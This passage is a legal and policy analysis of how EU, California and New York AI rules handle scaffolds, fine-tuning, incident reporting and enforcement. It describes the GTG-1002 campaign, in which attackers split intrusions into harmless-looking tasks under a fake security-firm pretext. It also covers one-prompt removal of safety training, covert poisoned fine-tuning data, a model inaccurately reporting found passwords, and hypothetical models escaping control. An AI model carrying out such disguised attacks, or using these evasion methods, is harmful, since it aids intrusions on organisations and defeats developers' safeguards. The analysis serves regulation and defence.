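SB 53 and the RAISE Act both mention scaffolds indirectly, by counting it as deployment when a developer supplies a frontier model to others for "combination with other software". A developer that offers its model through an API so that other companies can build agents on it is clearly deploying it.

Because deployment includes supplying a model to be combined with other software, the risk from a foreseeable scaffold can count as a catastrophic risk that a large developer should consider before release. Harm caused in combination with other software is excluded only if the model did not materially contribute to it.

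Neither law explains what counts as a material contribution. Suppose an agent breaks into a water company and causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model clearly contributed materially if it found the flaw, wrote the attack and chose the next step while the scaffold only passed messages, and clearly did not if an ordinary hacking program did all of that and the model only translated the program's menus. A scaffold that combines a model's suggestions with several specialised tools would be a harder case, but "materially contribute" does not require the model to be the main cause. Showing that the model would have failed without the scaffold is therefore not enough for the developer to fall outside the definition.

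This broad definition has little effect on when a transparency report is due. When an outsider writes a scaffold, the developer hasn't deployed a new model or modified an existing one, so it owes no new report. The outsider has combined the model with other software, which is a use the developer already made it available for.

Neither law otherwise closes this gap before harm occurs. Improved capability is not a critical safety incident, and the developer could be required to test the model again only if it had promised to do so in its own framework.

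A clause in New York's law lets a large developer argue after a disaster that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. The developer could therefore blame whoever built the scaffold, but the clause does not guarantee that this argument would succeed. It also does not specify who should have tested the model and scaffold together beforehand.

### What the scaffold's builder owes

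A company that writes scaffolds but trains no frontier model has no duties under the state laws, however much its software increases the capability of someone else's model.

The AI Act also regulates systems. A company that combines another developer's model with a scaffold and sells the result under its own name is the provider of an AI system, and its duties depend mainly on what the system is for. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm. If the system interacts directly with people, Article 50 generally requires the company to design it so that they know it is an AI.

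Heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls safety equipment in a power grid. When those rules take effect, the provider will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. But the Act's list of high-risk uses is based on a system's purpose rather than its general capability. An agent for finding software flaws is not on the list, so a company could make the agent much better at hacking without taking on any of these duties.

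A programmer who publishes a scaffold without a model is even less likely to have duties. Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs, and a scaffold can do very little of this on its own. It is arguably a component that becomes part of an AI system only when someone connects it to a model. Even if a regulator treated it as an AI system, Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. The programmer also doesn't become a provider of the underlying model, as someone who fine-tunes one sometimes does, because a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights.

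A builder who notices a dangerous gain in capability therefore has no general duty to tell the developer. The Code's reporting channels are for serious incidents, which don't include a better score on a hacking test.

### A public agent framework passes the limit

The flaw-explaining model from the earlier examples illustrates how the three instruments would apply. Its developer is large, has signed the Code and hosts the model itself. The company's Model Report said that its justification would fail if the model solved more than 20 of 50 hacking exercises. The model solved 12 in its last full test.

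On 1 March 2027 a group of volunteers publishes a free agent framework, a ready-made scaffold. It divides a job among several copies of a model, keeps notes on failed attempts and retries the promising ones. On 10 March a researcher reports online that the flaw-explaining model solves 31 of the 50 exercises using the framework. The developer's staff read the post on 12 March and reproduce the result a week later. Nobody has used the framework for an attack.

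| Question | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the developer reassess the model? | Yes | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so |
| Must it update or publish a report? | Yes, an updated Model Report for the AI Office | No | No |
| Must it report an incident? | No | No | No |
| Must it restrict the model? | Yes, as necessary, if the risk is or will soon be unacceptable | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so |
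| What do the volunteers owe? | Nothing under the Code, and probably nothing under the AI Act | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the Code, the case is unusually clear because the company set the limit itself. The company could argue that it became aware of the problem only when it reproduced the result on 19 March. The AI Office could reply that a detailed public report gave the company reasonable grounds to believe there was a problem on 12 March. A week is short compared with the time a full assessment takes. The company would need a much better explanation if it had read the post in March and not tried to reproduce the result until July.

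If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer also can't keep selling the model as before while it completes the paperwork. It might limit the number of requests one account can make in parallel, block the framework's typical pattern of use, or reserve the strongest version for vetted customers. Each measure would also affect harmless users, since most people who download an agent framework want help with ordinary work.

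In California and New York, the same company would not have to change anything after reading the post and reproducing the result, unless its framework contained a relevant promise. OpenAI has promised to update its reports after risky integrations, but only for models subject to the AI Act.

If an attacker used the framework a month later to copy a hospital's patient records, the developer would have to report a serious breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. California and New York would require no report unless the theft led to injuries or met another part of their definition of a reportable incident. State officials might therefore hear nothing from the developer about the framework or the first attack that used it.

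### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A real case followed much the same pattern. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which a group it called GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it to the Chinese state.

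The group built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to common tools for testing network security, without altering Claude's weights. The framework split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and the operators told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that turned out not to work.

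This account comes from Anthropic, which gave outsiders few technical details to check it against. The percentages measure Claude's share of the work, not how much more the attackers achieved by using it. A skilled group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, though it would probably have needed more people or time.

Anthropic signed the Code, so the Code's reporting rules are the obvious ones to apply. A successful intrusion into a government agency or a large company would normally be a serious cybersecurity breach. If Anthropic had learned on 15 September that Claude was involved in one, its first report would have been due by 20 September, before its investigation of about ten days had ended. The public announcement in November would not have counted as that report. The legal position also depends on which Claude model the attackers used, because the transition period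 for older models runs until August 2027.

The campaign also gave Anthropic grounds to consider updating its Model Report, because it was a serious incident and involved a new way of using the model. An update was necessary only if the campaign undermined Anthropic's justification. A justification that assumed attackers would ask Claude for advice, one question at a time, would have failed, while one that already allowed for a state-backed group with its own scaffold might still have been valid.

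Anthropic could have foreseen much of this scaffold. Claude Code was its own product, the security tools were widely available, and splitting a job among several agents was a known technique. Under Appendix 3.2, a full evaluation of such a model should therefore include similar combinations. The exact story the attackers told Claude was harder to predict, but pretending to be a security tester is an old trick. The Code also requires companies to test whether people can get around their safeguards.

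Neither state law was in force at the time, and the campaign would probably not have been a critical safety incident under either. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer, but here the attackers deceived the model. Anthropic could also have argued that the campaign was not the kind of autonomous cyberattack on the states' list, because the people who approved the main steps exercised meaningful oversight. But the exclusion for "other software" would not have helped the company, because Claude's contribution was clearly material.

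### Who should have the duty

The reasons for placing the duty on the model's developer are mainly practical. The developer can test its model with safeguards removed, which an outsider using the public version can't do, and it can often see how customers use the model. If it finds a problem in a model it hosts, it can add one safeguard that works across many scaffolds. It also earns money from the people who build on its model. An attacker such as GTG-1002 will not file a risk assessment for its scaffold, so a duty on scaffold builders would miss the cases that matter most.

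Developers can fairly object that they can't predict everything millions of users will write, and that a duty to answer for all of it would be unlimited. Such a duty could also encourage them to forbid outside scaffolds and make customers use the developer's own. That would benefit developers but hurt everyone else, because outside scaffolds sometimes work better, as *Finding the Right Fit* found. A developer that had released a model's weights could reassess the model but could no longer restrict the copies.

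The argument for putting the duty on builders is that they decide what to add. Builders choose whether an agent needs confirmation before it runs a program, how many copies of it can work at once and which computers it can reach. They know about these features before anyone else and can often remove a dangerous one with little effort.

But a general duty on builders would create a lot of work for little benefit. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, so a builder couldn't seriously assess each release. Their own results suggest that most changes of scaffold would make little difference to an ordinary programming score. Many builders are volunteers who have no access to a model without safeguards, and some would stop publishing if they had to predict every misuse of a general-purpose tool.

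The best arrangement would place most of the duty on the developer but limit it to what the developer can find out. The developer should retest its most capable models at set intervals and whenever it learns that one has passed a limit. These tests should use the strongest public scaffolds for each serious risk and a large computing budget. The Code comes close to this, though its lighter tests need not meet the elicitation standard and a signatory can leave fixed intervals out of its trigger points. California and New York would need a new duty, since neither state's law requires tests that the developer hasn't promised.

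Commercial scaffold builders could have a smaller duty. If a company's own tests show that its scaffold greatly improves a model's performance at something dangerous, the company should have to tell the model's developer before releasing the scaffold. This would take little extra work, because the company would already have the result. But it would also give companies a reason not to run such tests, so the main duty to look for such improvements should stay with the developer.

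## Capability added by other people's fine-tuning

Writing a scaffold for another company's model doesn't make someone its provider, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so under the AI Act a downstream modifier (a person or company that changes another provider's model) can become a provider too. Very few modifiers do enough training to qualify, although a tiny amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.

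### The one-third test

The AI Act recognises that people can fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when they become the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

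Suppose a security firm downloads an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, then fine-tunes it on a collection of software attacks using 3 × 10^23 operations. The firm has used 1% of the original computation. The threshold is a third of the original, or 10^25 operations, so the firm would need about 33 times as much computation to reach it.

Even 1% of the original training computation is a lot of fine-tuning. Training computation is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so fine-tuning a given model on 1% as much data takes about 1% as much computation. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the firm's 1% corresponds to 150 billion tokens and the one-third threshold to 5 trillion. A small fine-tune on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 5 million tokens, or one three-millionth of the original amount.

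Developers often keep their training computation secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 operations, the level above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

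| Original model | Fine-tuning | Threshold | Does the modifier become a provider? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^25, known | 3 × 10^23 | 10^25 | No |
| 3 × 10^25, known | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| 3 × 10^25, but the modifier can't know or estimate it | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 6 × 10^23, known | 3 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |

The second and third cases involve the same model and the same training, but the modifier has duties only if it doesn't know how much computing power the developer used. A modifier of a very large model therefore has good reason to estimate that amount.

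The last case is odder, because a firm that fine-tunes a weak model with 3 × 10^23 operations becomes a provider, but a firm that does the same to a model that took fifty times as much computation to train does not. The Commission says a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large models more harshly, since training on the same data requires more computation on a larger model. A threshold relative to the original model's training computation is a fair way to compare how much modifiers have done, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is.

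The Commission's draft guidelines had considered a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The security firm used a hundred times that amount, so it would have become a provider under that draft.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative and promises to assess each case individually, so it could argue that a much smaller fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The modifier could reply that the Commission's own FAQ presents the test almost as a fixed rule, under which modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

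The rule appears not to have changed since July 2025. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI are dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) dates them 18 July 2026, which is probably an error rather than a sign of a new version. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test now and says its approach may change as modifiers use more computing power.

### What a modifier owes above and below the threshold

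Recital 109 of the AI Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification. A company that passes the test with an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must normally also appoint a representative there.

If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the obligations of providers of such models. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and include an estimate of the computing power it used. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, interprets this as requiring full compliance with all the systemic-risk obligations.

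The guidelines apply recital 109 only to documentation, copyright and training data. A modifier might object that the recital refers to the obligations of general-purpose model providers without excluding systemic risk. The FAQ gives this objection some support, because it describes the duties after a significant modification as documenting the changes. But assessing the risk of a modification separately from the model would make little sense, since the danger comes from what the two can do together. If a model can already find software flaws and a modifier teaches it to exploit them, nobody can judge the second ability without considering the first.

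Below the threshold, the modifier has no duties as a provider of the model, and the Commission's reasoning suggests that responsibility falls on the original provider instead. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee much of what smaller modifications can do. In the example, the original developer should have considered before release that someone might fine-tune the model on software attacks.

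The Code supports this reading. Its testing standard requires a signatory to match the skill of likely misusers, who may well use fine-tuning, and a recital in the European Commission's safety chapter recognises the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers. Cooperation is realistic with a bank or software company that has a contract with the developer, but much less so with an anonymous person who has downloaded the weights.

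### Two readings of "frontier developer"

SB 53 has no one-third rule. Whether it covers a modifier depends on two definitions that are not fully consistent with each other. New York copied both.

Under the New York State Senate's version, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, such a model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power for it.

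Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^24. The altered model has a total of 2.01 × 10^26 operations behind it and is clearly a frontier model. Whether the company is a frontier developer depends on whose computation counts:

- **Own computation.** The company itself used only 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, so it isn't a frontier developer.
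- **Total computation.** The definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, so the company counts as having used the whole 2.01 × 10^26 and is a frontier developer.

The reading that counts only a person's own computation is much more convincing, because the definition refers to what "the person" has used. Under the other reading, those words would add almost nothing, and a student who fine-tuned a frontier model for $50 would have to publish a transparency report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine similarly concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers in New York, but it doesn't list fine-tuning among those activities.

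The own-computation reading leaves a gap of its own, as the second row shows:

| Original training | Another company's fine-tuning | Frontier developer, counting own computation | Frontier developer, counting the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 | Original developer only | Both |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Neither | The modifier |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Both | Both |

In the second row, the combined model was trained with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is arguably a frontier model, yet neither company used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. If a single company had done all the training, it would have had to publish a transparency report. Two companies could divide the work to avoid this duty, though a court would probably look closely at an arrangement with no other explanation.

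A company that has trained its own frontier model is already a frontier developer, so it may have to publish a transparency report when it fine-tunes someone else's. The duty covers a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model" and does not require the company to have trained the original. If a large laboratory substantially modified a competitor's open-weight frontier model by fine-tuning it and sold the result, it would probably have to publish a report, while a smaller company selling the same product would not.

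### Who reports an incident with an altered model

Both states require a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents related to "its" frontier models. Neither law specifies whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else fine-tunes it.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the 2 × 10^26-operation model with another 10^24 operations, and the altered copy escapes its user's control and injures two people. The original developer could argue that the copy is someone else's model, which the developer didn't alter, doesn't run and may never have seen. The state could reply that more than 99% of the computation behind the copy is the developer's. It could also point out that supplying a model for "modification" counts as deployment, so the developer released the model knowing that people would change it.

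The state has the better argument, mainly because of the law's purpose. If only the modifier's own computation counts, the modifier isn't a frontier developer and has no duty to report. If the original developer had no duty either, the authorities might not hear from anyone with technical knowledge of the model.

Even so, the kinds of reportable incident fit altered models unevenly:

- **Theft or unauthorised modification of weights** that leads to injury doesn't normally cover open weights, because the developer has allowed people to modify them. It does cover weights that someone stole and then fine-tuned.
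- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** fits well, since the definition covers harm to which the developer's deployment of the model materially contributed.
- **Loss of control** fits if the altered model acts on its own, as in the example, but not if a criminal directs it throughout.
- **Deception of the developer** hardly fits at all, because a copy on a stranger's computer isn't under the developer's controls or monitoring.

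When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that she and the legislature had agreed on several changes, according to a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under one of these changes, a developer reporting an incident that involved a frontier model modified by "an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of its knowledge of the incident.

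The legislature didn't enact that clause. It isn't in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the section of the Act that covers incident reports, or elsewhere in the bill that rewrote the Act. The nearest provisions let a developer amend a report when it learns more and let it argue that another person may be responsible for the harm.

The omission makes little difference to what a developer can write, because a report needs only a short and plain statement of the incident, and the developer can add that it has never had access to the altered model. The clause would have been more useful as evidence that the duty to report covers altered models at all. The memo suggests that it does, since there would be no reason to excuse gaps in a report that nobody had to make. But the governor's phrase "an incident report, if any" leaves the question open, and a court may give little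 weight to a promise that the legislature didn't carry out.

New York's new office could settle the matter by regulation. A sensible rule would require the original developer to report what it knows about an altered model and, if it can, identify who altered it. In California, the courts or the legislature would have to decide.

### How much a small fine-tune can change

Removing a model's refusals takes very little training. In February 2026, Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt undid the safety training of all 15 models they tested. This works because a model that refuses a request often still has the knowledge to answer it, so fine-tuning only has to stop the refusal.

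Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour elsewhere in ways the modifier didn't intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming. The researchers chose those questions to reveal the effect, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

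Adding a dangerous skill is harder. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it, but it was right to test what an attacker could make the model do. The result covers only the methods and data available in 2025, and attackers can later use better ones on the same weights.

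Decisions during the original training also affect what later fine-tuning can achieve. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, less than a thousandth of their original training data. But they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, so a scaffold with a search tool could make up for some of what the filtering removed.

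These results suggest that computing power is a very poor predictor of whether a fine-tune will remove safeguards, because almost any amount is enough. It predicts new skill somewhat better, since a model usually needs more training to learn something than to stop refusing. But new skill also depends heavily on the training data. Training on 150 billion tokens of Portuguese novels would use as much computing power as the security firm's fine-tune but help a hacker much less.

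None of the fine-tunes described here used close to a third of the original training compute, so a one-third rule misses the cheapest and best-documented way to make a released model more dangerous.

### Capability tests and the case for computing power

Duties could instead depend on what the altered model can do. The Commission's underlying standard is already whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third test is only a stand-in for that judgement. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure and leaves open the future use of benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Code's chairs also wanted the Commission to explore capability tests for systemic risk.

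Under a capability test, a modifier might become a provider if its version solved ten more of 50 standard hacking exercises than the original, or answered most of the dangerous requests that the original refused. The security firm might well meet the first condition, and someone who removed a model's refusals with an hour of training would meet the second.

Defenders of the current approach reply that a company must budget for computing power before it trains a model, so it can work out in advance whether it will have legal duties. It can learn what the altered model can do only after training, through tests that need expertise and, in biology, dangerous information. If duties depended on capability, a start-up that fine-tunes a model to summarise contracts would have to pay for hacking tests to prove that it had no duties.

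This is a strong argument for exempting ordinary modifiers, but not for a threshold as high as a third. If an hour on a chip costs roughly $2.50 and yields 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations, the security firm's fine-tune would cost about $540,000, and reaching the threshold would cost about $18 million. Few companies would spend that much on modifying a model when they could license a better one, and criminals wouldn't need to.

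New York's original bill set thresholds for spending as well as computing power. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from one. The final Act has neither spending test. A spending threshold is as easy to check in advance as a computing threshold, but it also misses the removal of safeguards, which costs far less than $5 million.

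A modifier also knows in advance what it is training the model to do. The Commission could keep the one-third test for most modifiers and add a smaller duty for companies that fine-tune a model with systemic risk on data about software attacks or dangerous biology, or fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. These companies would have to test the modified model for the relevant danger before offering it to others, and tell the original provider what they found. The duty would not apply to the contract-summarising start-up. It would require the security firm to run tests, but the firm probably runs them already because its customers want to know how good the model is.

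The proposal wouldn't stop an anonymous modifier who ignores the law. It also wouldn't catch cases like the one Betley and colleagues found, where the effect of fine-tuning extends far beyond the subject of the training data. The main safeguard for those cases has to be the original developer's own testing.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Many customers fine-tune a model without ever having access to its weights. The travel agency from the start of this report, for example, could upload its past correspondence to the developer, which would run the training and keep the altered weights on its own servers. The agency would then send requests to its custom version just as it would to the standard model.

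The European Commission hasn't settled who counts as the modifier in this arrangement, but says that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the modifier would often be the developer. The one-third test then wouldn't apply, because the guidelines treat any further development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's duty to assess systemic risk would continue through every custom version. If the agency is the modifier instead, it is far below the threshold and has no duties as a provider of the model.

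The developer can assess the fine-tuning service as a whole, including what a malicious customer could do with it, before opening it to customers. Writing a new Model Report for each of 20,000 custom versions would be excessive. Under the Code, the developer would need to reassess only if something materially undermined the justification, such as a discovery that customers could routinely train away the safeguards.

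A developer that hosts fine-tuned models can guard against misuse by checking who the customer is, screening the training examples, and testing the altered model on a few hundred dangerous requests before the customer can use it. Once the model is in use, the developer can filter its answers or switch it off. Testing 20,000 versions with 300 requests each would take 6 million requests, a small number for a company that serves hundreds of millions of users.

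Screening the examples isn't enough by itself. Xander Davies and colleagues (2025) built training sets from examples that each looked harmless but together taught a model to answer harmful multiple-choice questions in a hidden code. A filter that examines one example at a time can't be expected to detect this, so the developer also needs to look for patterns across a customer's data and monitor how the customer uses the finished model.

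In California and New York, hosted fine-tuning again raises the question of what counts as a "substantially modified" model. The developer applies the training and makes the result available to a customer, so it deploys a modified version. A custom version that writes in an airline's house style clearly wouldn't need a new transparency report, but one trained for a security company's attack simulations might. Large developers set their own test in their frameworks, so they would do well to address custom versions there explicitly.

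### Which duties still work for open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all those controls over downloaded copies, but it keeps its duties if the model has systemic risk.

| Duty under the Code | Does it still work after the weights are public? |
| --- | --- |
| Testing what a skilled misuser could do with fine-tuning | Yes, but it does most good before release |
| Making safeguards robust to fine-tuning | Only through what the developer built into the weights before release |
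| Filtering requests and answers | Only on the developer's own service |
| Monitoring | Yes, through public sources and outside researchers |
| Updating the Model Report | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | Yes, if the developer learns that its model was involved |
| Restricting or withdrawing the model | Only for later versions and the developer's own downloads |

Robustness is the most important duty. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and requires the signatory to take its release strategy into account. A refusal that an outsider can remove with one prompt may be adequate for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where other controls also apply, but it protects very little once the weights are open. The developer of an open-weight model should assume that the refusals will be removed and ask whether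 the risk would still be acceptable. If not, the developer can filter the training data more thoroughly, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or keep the weights private.

The safety margin, which allows for capability gains after the assessment, should also be wider for open-weight models. If the margin proves too narrow, a company that hosts its model can correct it by changing the service. With open weights, the margin has to be enough for as long as anyone uses the copies, even as fine-tuning methods keep improving.

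Suppose the developer of the flaw-explaining model publishes its weights on 1 February 2027, and in June a volunteer posts a fine-tuned copy that solves 30 of the 50 hacking exercises, above the developer's limit of 20. The developer's search of public repositories should find the copy, and the result gives it reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed. The developer must then reassess the model and update the Model Report, even though the volunteer used far too little computing power to become a provider.

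The developer can then take down its own download and ask the hosting site to remove the altered copy, but neither step removes copies that people have already saved. The reassessment is more useful for the next version. The developer may have planned to publish that version in September, and can now keep it on its own servers instead. The AI Office can also use the updated report as an early warning when it examines other developers' open models.

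A developer can also use its licence to restrict dangerous uses. The European Commission accepts that an open-source licence may contain such restrictions if they are proportionate and safety-related. These terms can influence companies with a reputation to protect and give the developer grounds to act against a business that sells an "uncensored" version, but they won't deter a criminal group.

A company can also become a model's provider without doing any training. Under the guidelines, this happens if a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market and the company builds that model into a system it sells in the EU. The company could then be responsible for the whole model, even though a firm that used 1% of the original computation to teach another model about software attacks might have no duties.

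Public bodies can also test open weights without the developer's help. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on Politico's reporting, describes two EU efforts. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers in a wider comparison that includes American and European models. A Commission spokesperson said the centre had not negotiated special access with the Chinese developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also experimenting with several Chinese models.

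Outsiders can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open-weight model themselves and measure the capabilities that remain, whereas with a closed model they depend on the developer for a version without safeguards. This is an advantage of open release, particularly for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which haven't signed the Code. It would be more useful if the two agencies repeated their tests every few months on the best fine-tuned copies in circulation, because an attacker would choose those.

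## Supervision, penalties and proposed extensions

A Model Report or an incident report gives a regulator only the developer's account. In the EU, the AI Office can demand the evidence behind that account and test the model itself. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give state officials no comparable power, so those officials depend much more on what the companies write.

### How the AI Office can follow up a report

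The AI Act makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office does this work for it. The office doesn't approve models before release, so a developer can't treat its silence after receiving a Model Report as agreement.

Suppose the developer of the flaw-explaining model learned in March 2027 that a public agent framework had pushed the model past the limit in its Model Report, and did nothing. The Act provides for three steps:

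1. **Ask for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. Here it would want to know when staff read about the framework and what tests they ran afterwards.
2. **Test the model (Article 92).** The AI Office can evaluate the model, or have independent experts do so, if the documents don't settle whether the company has complied or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The provider must give access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The office could then run the 50 hacking exercises with the public framework.
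3. **Request measures (Article 93).** If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce it. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request risks a fine.

The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. For a model already on sale, a binding promise within a few weeks may protect the public better than a fine after a long dispute.

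Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and EU representatives, but oddly not with Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties. To obtain an overdue risk assessment, the Commission would have to request it as information, evaluate the model itself or threaten a fine. The threat of a fine will probably be enough in most cases.

Outsiders can also prompt an inquiry. This matters because a company that neglects its monitoring won't file the update that would alert the office. Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Article 89 allows companies that build systems on a model to complain about its provider, as the travel agency could if the developer refused to explain a new tool. A researcher who only tests models has no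 such right, and would have to persuade the panel or write to the office informally.

The AI Office sent information requests in late August 2026, less than a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. These requests are not findings that a company has broken the law.

### Where reports go in California and New York

In California, Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, also requires members of the public to state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, which outsiders will often not know.

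Cal OES can pass what it receives to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 it must produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain little about the break-ins of summer 2026, because an official said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold.

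SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand test results, inspect a model or impose a fine. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Even if the state wins, the case might not clarify companies' duties to monitor models and report incidents, because responsibility for an attack is a separate question.

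New York's new office is somewhat better equipped. Large developers must pay its running costs in proportionate shares, so its budget doesn't depend on winning lawsuits. Each developer must also name three contacts, the first of whom receives the office's inquiries. The law does not expressly require the developer to answer them. The office must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General.

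From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the Act. It could act sooner by making rules, because the Act lists "post-critical safety incident information" among the further material the office may consider requiring. Such a rule could require a developer to explain later why an incident happened, which the developer's first incident report need not do.

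### What a $20 billion company could pay

Suppose the developer of the flaw-explaining model had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion last year. Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the developer could be fined up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Ten violations could therefore cost the developer up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York.

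Neither state law specifies how to count violations. If the company promised quarterly hacking tests for five models and skipped one quarter, the state could allege one violation or five. Even five would cost the company at most $5 million in California, which is a little over two hours of its revenue.

The difference between Europe and California is somewhat smaller than the maximum penalties suggest. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine. A company could also lose customers over a public lawsuit in California, whatever the penalty. But a company that weighs only the fines against the cost of testing has much more reason to comply in Europe.

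The penalties also cover different failures:

| Failure after release | EU | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer doesn't monitor its model | Yes, if this breaches its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Only if its framework promised monitoring |
| It ignores a dangerous scaffold that someone else wrote | Yes, on the same condition | Only if its framework promised a reassessment |
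| It substantially modifies the model without publishing a transparency report | No duty to publish one, but a missing risk assessment can lead to a fine | Yes |
| It misses the deadline for reporting an incident | Yes, if this amounts to undue delay | Yes |
| It refuses to give the regulator information or access | Yes | No specific penalty |

The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so neither state can impose them on a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

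For monitoring, the most important state penalty is the one for a company's failure to follow its own framework, but it is easy to overlook. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists penalties for unpublished documents, false statements and unreported incidents, but omits this one.

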